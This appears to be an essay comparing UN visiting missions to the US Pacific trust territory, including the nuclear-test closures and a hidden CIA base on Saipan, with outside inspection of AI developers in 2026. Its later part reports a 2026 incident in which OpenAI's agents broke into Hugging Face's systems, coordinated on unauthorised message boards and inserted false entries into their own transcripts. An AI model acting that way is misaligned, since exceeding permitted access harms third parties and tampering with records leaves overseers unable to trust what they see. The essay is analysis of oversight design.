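Other members of the Security Council had little power to get better terms. The US representative said he would not vote against two amendments his government disliked, because he thought it improper to use a veto on an agreement to which his country was a party. But he added that his government could withdraw the draft if the amendments passed, and the Council rejected both. One concerned trade, and the other would have let the Council change or end the agreement by its own decision. Without that power, the Council could not remove Article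 13 unless the United States consented.

### Two Councils and no supervisor for security

The UN Security Council took up the procedures for Article 13 at its *Two Hundred and Twentieth Meeting* (1947), on 15 November, with Warren Austin of the United States in the chair. It referred the question to a committee of experts, who disagreed about Article 83. Most thought the Security Council was obliged to use the Trusteeship Council's help, but two thought the Security Council was free to choose and wanted it to decide case by case.

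The majority's view prevailed on 7 March 1949, by eight votes to none with three abstentions. The Trusteeship Council would examine reports and petitions and send missions on the Security Council's behalf. The Security Council would receive notice of every report and petition on arrival, in time to stop the Trusteeship Council from acting on anything that involved security.

Under this arrangement, inspectors visited the islands in 1950 and 1953, much as they did other trust territories, but in practice nobody supervised security there. The Trusteeship Council could not deal with security matters, and the Security Council, which could, took no further decisions on the territory in the years the study covers. By 1954 the Security Council's members had received six reports from the Trusteeship Council, but the Security Council had considered none of them. The United Nations' later study of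 the same title, *Article 83* for 1969 to 1978, records no action on the reports in those years either. The Security Council was unlikely to act against the United States, a permanent member that could veto its decisions.

### Eniwetok and Bikini

Two weeks after Austin chaired the November meeting, the United States closed Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Austin (1947) notified the Security Council by letter that the United States was suspending periodic visits there until further notice but keeping the provisions on annual reports and petitions.

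The U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1947) is a telegram advising Austin how to handle the notice. It describes the closure as a "unilateral act not dependent on SC action" and suggests telling other delegates that a debate might be unnecessary. In case they wanted one, the Department drafted a statement for him. The statement explained that the tests needed an isolated place with few inhabitants, and that Eniwetok had about 145. It also said that their chiefs and elders had agreed to move to Ujelang, another atoll, and had "expressed complete satisfaction" with the plans. John Hood of Australia, the Security Council's President for December, proposed that the Council take note of the letter and leave discussion until the experts had reported. The experts did not report that year, and no debate took place.

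The United States closed Bikini in the same way, through its *Letter dated 2 April 1953 from the Representative of the United States* (UN Security Council, 1953). It had moved Bikini's people away in 1946, before the trusteeship began, to test atomic bombs there, so the closure kept missions out of an uninhabited atoll. The closure took effect about three weeks after that year's visiting mission finished its tour. According to a press release attached to the letter, Eniwetok was too small for the growing weapons programme. In 1947 the State Department's draft had called Bikini unsuitable because it had too little land.

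Eniwetok and Bikini were the only places closed under Article 13 by the mid-1950s, according to the United Nations study, and the Security Council never considered either closure. The United States had announced both and given its reasons. But because nobody debated the notices, it never had to explain why it stopped visits indefinitely instead of readmitting missions between test series.

### The people outside the closed atolls

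The closures did not cover the people the United States had moved, so missions could still visit them. The mission of 1959 devoted a section of its report to them, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Report on the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1959). Its members came from China, Belgium, Burma and Italy. They learned about the four affected communities in different ways:

| Community | What had happened | How the 1959 mission learned about it |
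|---|---|---|
| Bikini | Moved in 1946, on the island of Kili from 1948 | Flew over Kili but could not meet the people |
| Eniwetok | Moved to Ujelang in 1947 | Met the people on Ujelang |
| Uterik | Evacuated after fall-out from a 1954 test, returned that year | Heard from officials that all was well |
| Rongelap | Evacuated after the same fall-out, returned in 1957 | Visited the village and held a meeting |

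The 167 people from Bikini had the most trouble adjusting. They had moved twice before reaching Kili, where the fishing was poor. A typhoon had destroyed the schooner the administration bought for them. The mission thought the island looked good from the air. It recommended restoring the Kili people's settlement on nearby Jaluit, which a typhoon had also damaged, so that they could fish there.

In 1956 the High Commissioner agreed to pay the Bikini people $325,000 for the use of their atoll, and he paid the Eniwetok people $175,000. Most of the money went into trust funds, which paid the Bikini people about $20,000 a year and the Eniwetok people about $10,000, or roughly $120 and $73 for each person originally moved. The High Commissioner, who had negotiated the price, also administered the Bikini fund.

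The mission was more useful on Ujelang. The Eniwetok people asked for help with planting and for a radio to reach the district centre in an emergency. Officials at the meeting promised a radio within two months and said an agricultural agent would be back within days. The requests were small, and the next mission could check whether the administration had met them.

Rongelap was much harder for four diplomats to judge. Its people were proud of their new houses, but they feared that radiation had poisoned the fish and killed some of the coconut palms. Some asked whether their own exposure in 1954 would have lasting effects. The mission admitted that it lacked the scientific knowledge to allay these fears, so it asked a United States Atomic Energy Commission medical team on its annual visit to address them.

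The scientists said that late effects were possible but unlikely, and that only coconut crabs were unsafe to eat because of radiation. Some fish near the reefs were poisonous, which the scientists attributed to a natural poisoning known in the Marshalls long before the tests. The mission printed the team's summary of its four-year survey as an annex.

The scientists may have been honest, and they did not deny the risk. But they worked for the agency that ran the tests, and nobody on the mission could question their measurements. Rongelap was open to visitors, so Article 13 was not the obstacle. The Council's rules allowed experts to assist missions, and an anthropologist had accompanied the 1947 mission to Samoa. A mission with its own radiation specialist could at least have asked to see the data.

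Earlier in the 1950s the administration had also defended the tests in general terms. In *Statement by Mr. Frank E. Midkiff*, Midkiff, then High Commissioner, promised the Marshallese fair compensation and endorsed Mason Sears's reasons for choosing Eniwetok and Bikini. Sears had backed a timetable for Tanganyika in 1954, against his own government's position, but he spoke for the government on the atolls.

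### Saipan

Saipan is in the Mariana Islands, north of Guam. The CIA has refused most requests for its records on the island. The best account of the training base, Russell's *The Capitol Hill Complex* (2025), therefore draws on declassified Navy papers, a small set of CIA documents and the memories of people who had lived and worked there.

Admiral Arthur Radford commanded the Pacific Fleet and was also High Commissioner of the trust territory. On 28 October 1950 he ordered the civil administrator of Saipan to reserve part of the north of the island for the Asian Refugee Foundation, supposedly a charity. The administrator could enter the area only when the foundation's manager wanted a particular service, and he had no authority to inspect the foundation's supplies.

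The foundation was a CIA front. In early 1951 the CIA replaced it with another, the Far Eastern Foundation. Late that year two groups of Chinese recruits, one of 127 men and one of 182, arrived at its compound, where instructors trained many of them in parachuting, explosives and guerrilla tactics for missions on the Chinese mainland. The base later operated as the Naval Technical Training Unit, and in 1957 its offices and staff housing moved to a new hillside town with a school and a nightclub. A writer quoted by the Pacific Island Times (2020) recalled that half of Saipan was off limits even to its residents.

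The United Nations study covers the first few years of the secret base on Saipan but lists no closure there. Closing the north of the island under Article 13 would have been legally simple, but the United States had told the Security Council that it would give notice whenever it used the clause. A notice about Saipan would have shown the Soviet Union where to look. The clause suited nuclear tests, which the United States was willing to announce, but was of little use for a base it wanted to hide.

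The Navy saw early on that the base and the trusteeship were hard to combine. In 1951 the Department of the Interior, which was taking over the territory, wanted to put its headquarters on Saipan. Navy officials objected that the necessary security measures might prove "embarrassingly restrictive" for the civil administration of a UN trusteeship. The United States later returned Saipan to Navy control.

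Regular missions toured the territory in 1953, 1956, 1959 and 1961, all while the base existed. The 1959 mission covered Saipan, Tinian and Rota in two days, 21 and 22 February. Rear Admiral W. L. Erdman, who commanded the Navy's forces in the Marianas, and another naval officer escorted it in the Saipan district. An anthropologist on the High Commissioner's staff accompanied it everywhere else in the territory. The report's introduction gives these dates and names but doesn't record which parts of Saipan the members saw or whether the admiral mentioned the training.

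The Saipan Tribune article *Cold War covert activities on Saipan, elsewhere in the region* says the base temporarily closed or disguised its activities when UN missions came and resumed training when they left. This later newspaper account is weaker evidence than the Navy's own orders but is consistent with them. The 1959 mission could hardly have missed a new town on a hill, but it might easily have accepted the town as a naval training unit, especially if the instructors had stopped work for two days in the camps at the north and east of the island.

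Many islanders knew more than that. The base employed hundreds of them, and former employees and other residents told Russell about night flights and convoys of covered trucks. A resident of Tanapag, a village next to the base, told Pacific Worlds, a website on island communities, of hearing from older relatives who worked for the military that the CIA ran the base. Members who talked to villagers in private might have learned this. But they had two days for three islands, and many of the people who knew most depended on the base for their wages.

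The mission's membership also did little to help uncover the CIA base. Its chairman, Chiping Kiang, represented the Nationalist Chinese government in Taiwan, which then held China's UN seat. Nationalist recruits had trained on Saipan, though he may not have known. The Soviet Union, which had the strongest motive to expose the base, was not invited to nominate a member until the 1973 mission, about ten years after the CIA had left.

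The secrecy also probably no longer protected the base from China, the government it was aimed at. In November 1952 Chinese troops shot down a CIA aircraft in Manchuria and captured John Downey, an officer who had visited trainees on Saipan. Russell thinks Downey's interrogators no doubt learned about the island's role. If so, the Chinese government probably knew more about Saipan than later UN inspectors did.

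The UN's records showed that missions could not go to Eniwetok or Bikini. But they listed Saipan on the 1959 itinerary, so a reader would have had no reason to think that the visitors had missed anything there.

### A vote before the mission came

In 1962 the United States turned the hillside town on Saipan over to the civilian administration. The following year people in the Northern Marianas, the island group that includes Saipan, held a referendum on their political future, ahead of the mission due in 1964. The timing was sensible, though it does not prove that they chose the date for the mission. Missions had only a few days for each district and, without a vote count, had to judge opinion from meetings and letters.

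This was an improvement on the 200,000 communications that the Togoland mission received in 1955, but a mission that arrived after the vote could ask how the organisers had worded the question and run the count but could not observe either.

American officials also arranged events around visits. In February 1959 Kiang presented the Yap Islands Congress with its charter on behalf of the High Commissioner, and a week later he did the same for Dublon, a municipality in Truk. The gesture was courteous and gave the new bodies some prestige, but it also meant that the chief inspector was presenting the American administration's reforms before he had reported on them.

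The Council sent observers when the Northern Marianas voted in June 1975 on becoming a commonwealth in union with the United States. The United States invited the mission, and Australia, France and the United Kingdom nominated its members. The Soviet delegate objected that sending a mission would help to break up the trust territory, but was outvoted 4 to 1. By then most governing states had left the system, and missions no longer had the old balance of two members from governing states and two from the others. The regular mission of 1976 had two members, one French and one British.

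Not all islanders saw the UN as an ally. The Marianas district legislature had sent the Council a resolution denying that the UN had "any legal rights over the lives" of its people, and it threatened to secede from the trust territory by force if necessary. The Congress of Micronesia, the territory's elected legislature, wanted more UN attention and invited the General Assembly's committee on decolonization to visit. But the United States insisted that only the Trusteeship Council should send missions to a strategic area.

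### Judging its own secrets

The United States had a reasonable case for deciding alone which areas to close. It could hardly show delegates from rival states around a nuclear test site, and the obvious alternative was to let the Security Council decide, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any closure. If the agreement had required approval for closures, the United States would probably have withdrawn its draft, as it threatened to do over trade rules, and the islanders might then have had no missions at all. Because of Article 13, inspectors visited Ujelang and Rongelap and published what the people there told them.

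But the agreement could have limited the power to close areas without giving the Soviet Union a veto. For example, each closure could have expired after a few years unless the United States gave new reasons for it. In February 1947 the United States told the Security Council that Article 13 would not affect any future international system for inspecting atomic energy, so it accepted in principle that outsiders might one day enter places like Eniwetok. The great powers never agreed on such a system during the years of the tests, and the closures had no other limit.

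The effects of the tests also spread well beyond the atolls named in the closure notices and lasted long after testing ended. Between 1969 and 1978 the Council examined 53 written petitions from the territory, many about war damage, land and the resettlement of the people of Bikini and Eniwetok. It took note of them in batches and adopted no resolution on the substance of any. Some years later Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the Bikini people, told the Council that they had argued before it for six years that the United States had broken the trusteeship agreement by failing to clean up their atoll. The year before his statement, they had asked the Council to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice.

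## Inspecting AI developers in 2026, compared with the visiting missions

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and outsiders usually need a company's permission to check how safely it builds them. In the second half of 2026, two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave some outsiders access.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the UN's visiting missions, although they resemble AI evaluation more closely in one respect. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas a mission arrived on dates the governing state had agreed to, and most AI evaluators enter a company at its invitation.

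### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents and had not asked them to do this. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people carried out the investigation and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

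OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for fixing the problem. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

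The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions.

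OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It let the investigators quote the agents' written reasoning only thirty times, though their private report to the company contained more than a hundred such quotations. They paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. They stated at the top that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

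### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI, partly because of the incident at OpenAI. He promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

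METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's work from outside. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, after reading an unredacted copy. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public version of another report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviews like these depend heavily on what the company sends.

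On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR the access Amodei had promised. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove material only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that if METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content.

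Anthropic does not give every evaluator these terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the company has three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, has the lowest level, at which evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, and only METR has reached the highest level.

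Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should hold none of its equity and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's usual policy is to refuse payment for such assessments, which helps with the financial part. But a team is hard to call operationally independent when the company it is evaluating supplies its computers, offices and software.

### What governments can ask for

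The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate serious risks across the EU or, if the documents it has requested are not enough, to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission appoints any outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and set a deadline. Since August 2026, a developer that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets, which limits what it can publish.

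American arrangements rely more on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking for a month's access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to "partner" with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Because the companies pledged only to partner, they can presumably choose their own auditors and negotiate pay, scope and publication with them.

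Illinois is due to begin audits of AI developers in 2028. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the state's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported. A state-required audit does not depend on a company's goodwill, but nobody can tell how strict the auditors will be until they start work.

The table below sets the three arrangements with the clearest terms beside those of the missions.

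| | Visiting missions | Investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | Trusteeship Council | OpenAI, by agreement with METR and Redwood | Anthropic | Commission |
| Who sets time and scope | Council, with dates agreed with the host | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | Continuing access on Anthropic's terms | Commission |
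| What the host can keep back | Areas closed for security, in the Pacific Islands only | The main model and other non-public information | Customer data, privileged material, some architecture details | Little, once the Commission makes a formal request |
| Who controls publication | Council at first, later mostly the mission | Investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after narrow redactions | Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

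### Choosing the inspectors

A developer should not choose its own inspectors. The Trusteeship Council chose the members of every visiting mission, and the country administering the territory had at most one vote. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided which evaluators to admit, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be lenient.

METR acknowledged in its August report that it depends on good working relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this concern influenced their judgement while they were negotiating edits and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The members of the 1948 mission to Tanganyika faced similar pressure, but Britain alone could not have kept them off the next mission.

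Few people outside the AI companies know enough to assess their systems. The Council had the same problem in 1947, when it sent a former colonial governor to Samoa, and in 1959, when its diplomats could not question American scientists on Rongelap. A public body that chose AI evaluators for their independence might get people the company's engineers could easily mislead.

A public body could, however, pick METR. The expertise would be the same, but Anthropic could no longer replace an evaluator that had annoyed it. Because METR also does other work with Anthropic, the company has kept METR staff on those projects from seeing the embedded team's work. That protects Anthropic's information, but METR still has an interest in staying on good terms with a company it works with in several ways.

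### Dates and length of stay

Continuous access is better than a short visit agreed months ahead, because a company cannot tidy up for an inspection that never stops, and evaluators can follow up on gaps they find.

Return visits added a lot to the investigation at OpenAI. After the first two days, the investigators had questions about how the company had assembled its data, so they went back on 5 August to ask them. They returned again on 15 August because they had noted in their second report that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set. The 1948 mission to Tanganyika also left questions open, but the next inspectors did not arrive until 1951.

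The drawback of staying is that inspectors can become colleagues. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Evaluators need this openness, but after a year or two the team may find the company's explanations more natural than an outsider would. Visiting missions had many other faults, but six weeks was too short for this one to develop. Rotating the evaluators would help, but the team would lose people just as they had learned their way around.

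Staying longer also doesn't guarantee enough time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's evaluators may run short of time because of paperwork, as the 1950 mission did because of travel in the Pacific, and a longer stay will not solve this if the company produces documents faster than six people can read them.

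### The host's records and the host's tools

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI at least as much as the Pacific missions depended on their hosts for transport, routes and interpreters. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read.

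The investigators gave most of the transcript reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A visiting mission that relied on the administration's interpreters would have had much the same worry.

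Unlike most visiting missions, the investigators could test what the host had given them. The fuller set from August contained 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their set. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

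A sample of 100 can reliably detect large gaps but may miss small ones. If agents missing from the set had written 10 per cent of the messages, the sample would almost certainly have included some of theirs. If they had written 3 per cent, there was about a one in twenty chance that it would include none. The test also covered only the main board. For other parts of the same software, the investigators relied mostly on OpenAI's estimate that these carried no more than 5 per cent of the agents' messages.

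It is acceptable for inspectors to depend on their host when they can choose their own sample. The 1948 mission did this in a small way when it visited one sisal estate in Tanganyika without the growers arranging the visit.

The test had a weakness because OpenAI had also extracted the file from which METR drew its sample. Nothing suggests that the company altered the file, but a dishonest host could have done so without the test revealing it. Embedded evaluators who can query a company's systems directly would be in a better position, provided their tools show them everything.

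### After an incident

OpenAI agreed to an investigation about two weeks after its agents' attack ended, and the findings came out four weeks later, which is faster than the visiting missions ever worked. But OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions, so the investigators were in much the same position as a special mission under the Council's rule 97, which needed the host's consent. France refused a special mission to Togoland in 1955.

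Companies should accept a duty to admit investigators before an incident triggers it, while none of them knows which incident that will be. France kept its earlier commitment to periodic visits even while it refused the special mission. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A standing rule would need to define "serious" in advance, because a company in the middle of a scandal will prefer a narrow definition.

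Such a duty might make companies slower to admit incidents. METR's investigators worried about discouraging disclosure, and a company could keep quiet about a small incident it would otherwise have reported voluntarily if reporting it meant letting in three outsiders. The worry is weaker when the incident harms someone else, because the victim can report it too, as Hugging Face did when it published its own account of the break-in.

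Incidents that stay inside a company are harder to inspect, and embedded evaluators are most valuable for these. The Togoland study relied on a regular mission that happened to be due, whereas METR's team is already at Anthropic and can publish what it learns about incidents.

### People who disagree with the company

In 1955, the visiting mission to the French Cameroons refused letters sent through organisations that France had dissolved. An AI developer cannot ban a political party, but it decides who works for it and can use contracts to limit what they say after they leave.

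METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. METR had asked to meet people who were investigating the incident for the company. These researchers were the right people to explain the data, but they were more like the district officers who briefed a visiting mission than the petitioners who wrote to it. None of them had an obvious reason to complain about the company's safeguards, which were outside the investigation's scope.

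Evaluators should be free to hear from anyone, including people the company has dismissed, and the company should not decide whose information counts. In the Cameroons this would have meant opening the letters, and at an AI developer it would mean a written promise that current and former employees may speak to evaluators in confidence, whatever their contracts say. Anthropic's encouragement to share information partly does this for current staff, but a worried employee needs to know what will happen if a manager finds out. The promise would also have to protect people better than the right to petition did, because local authorities were sent copies of petitions handed to a mission.

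A company could fairly reply that former employees may have grievances or work for competitors, and that they know secrets the evaluators don't need to hear. France's supporters made similar arguments against the banned party's letters, but the 506 specific complaints from the Cameroons show what can be lost by setting aside all the letters at once. METR's team has already signed binding agreements with Anthropic, so they should keep any secrets they hear confidential.

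### Closed areas and trade secrets

The United States had openly closed Eniwetok and Bikini, so readers of a mission's report could take those gaps into account, but they could not do the same for the secret base on Saipan. AI developers should therefore say publicly what they are withholding and why.

Anthropic does fairly well by this standard, since it set the categories in advance and lets METR object to particular cuts. In August, OpenAI claimed a much broader power to make cuts. Its investigators partly made up for this by marking the gaps, one of which looks important. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack, and the agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour arose in training. Readers could see that something was missing, but the missing material concerned the question that most needed an answer.

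Model architecture may become a similar gap at Anthropic. The company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. Clubic reported that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. Anthropic will therefore decide for itself when to share them, as the United States did with its own secrets under Article 13 of its trusteeship agreement. But architecture details lose their commercial value within a few years at most, so a company could agree to release them to evaluators after a fixed period.

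Public notices cannot reveal a closure that a company wants to hide, though, and rules about notices would not have uncovered the Saipan base. An evaluator with access similar to an ordinary risk assessor's could also miss a project that the company keeps from most of its own staff. Inspectors who stay for a long time and can talk to any employee have a better chance of finding something hidden than the 1959 mission had in its two days in the Marianas.

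### Corrections before and after publication

AI evaluators and developers should disagree in print, as visiting missions and their hosts did.

The publication on 26 August looks similar, in that OpenAI and the outside investigators released separate reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Fortune). But OpenAI had commented on the investigators' drafts, and the investigators had changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as correcting errors. OpenAI also used their work in its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report until it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

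Britain's reply to the 1948 report on Tanganyika shows why it is better to publish disagreements than to settle them in private. Because both texts were public, readers could compare the two sides' figures on land and find faults in both. If Britain had corrected the draft privately, the mission's report would have had fewer mistakes, but readers would not have learned how far the two sides disagreed.

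Companies have a better case for early corrections than Britain had. A company can lose customers within hours of a false claim about a security failure, and a reply six weeks later will not bring them back. Some information is also dangerous to publish. Evaluators could address both concerns by giving the company a short, fixed time to point out factual errors and security risks, and publishing a list of the resulting changes. The company could then dispute the evaluators' emphasis in its own report, where readers would know the opinion was the company's.

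### Recommending a date

AI evaluators should recommend specific, near-term steps, as the 1962 mission to New Guinea did. They should also keep forecasts, such as the 1954 mission's estimate of when Tanganyika could become self-governing, separate from their findings.

Much of the argument about AI is about speed. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he then outlined a law that would combine embedded evaluators and audits with limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Such a law would put evaluators under pressure to say how long a limit should last. Their guess might well be better than anyone else's, as the Tanganyika mission's was, and still be wrong by a factor of three.

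However, the case for inspectors doing more than reporting facts is stronger than it looks. METR's investigators could not assess OpenAI's planned fixes, so readers learned much more about what the agents had done than about whether it could happen again.

Another problem with asking evaluators only to check compliance is that the company wrote the practices they check. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. This is useful, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an evaluator could truthfully report that Anthropic had kept every promise while the public was still at risk. Missions did not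 have this problem, since the UN Charter set the goals of trusteeship and the governing states had agreed to them.

Evaluators need some freedom to criticise the standard. For example, they could recommend that a company start keeping records of all its agents' actions by a certain month, and explain why its present rule falls short. Governments and companies could still decide how fast the whole industry should go.

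### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is that AI developers are companies. The UN could not force a governing state to admit a special mission, and nobody could fine France for refusing one. A legislature can order a company to admit inspectors it chooses, and the AI Act already lets the Commission do something close to this. According to The Decoder, Amodei himself wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Most of the missions' lessons about working with a reluctant host would matter less under such a law.

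Governments have reasons to go easy on AI companies. American officials want the country's developers to stay ahead of China's, and the access requested in the June order was a third of what an earlier draft had proposed. Governing states on the Council tended to be understanding about one another's difficulties, and a national regulator may be just as understanding towards companies it regards as strategic assets.

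Another difference is that a mission could not repeat a village meeting to check what people had said, whereas evaluators can reread a transcript and share copies of it. They can usually rerun a model under different conditions, though OpenAI's investigators could not do this with the model they most needed. These advantages should make AI inspections more reliable than the missions were.

The AI systems under inspection can tamper with the records. The investigators found that agents had inserted false entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Visiting missions had to consider whether the governing state was misleading them. AI evaluators have to consider whether the company is misleading them, and also whether its systems have misled both the company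 and the evaluators. Even when the company is honest, evaluators therefore need records that the agents cannot access.

Finally, an AI developer has no close equivalent to the inhabitants of a trust territory, thousands of whom told the UN how their government treated them. Employees come closest, but they chose to work there, many profit from the company's success, and they are not the people it is most likely to harm. Most of those people live elsewhere and know nothing about how the company tests its models. In July the victim was another company, which could describe the attack on its own systems but could not have known what had gone wrong inside OpenAI.
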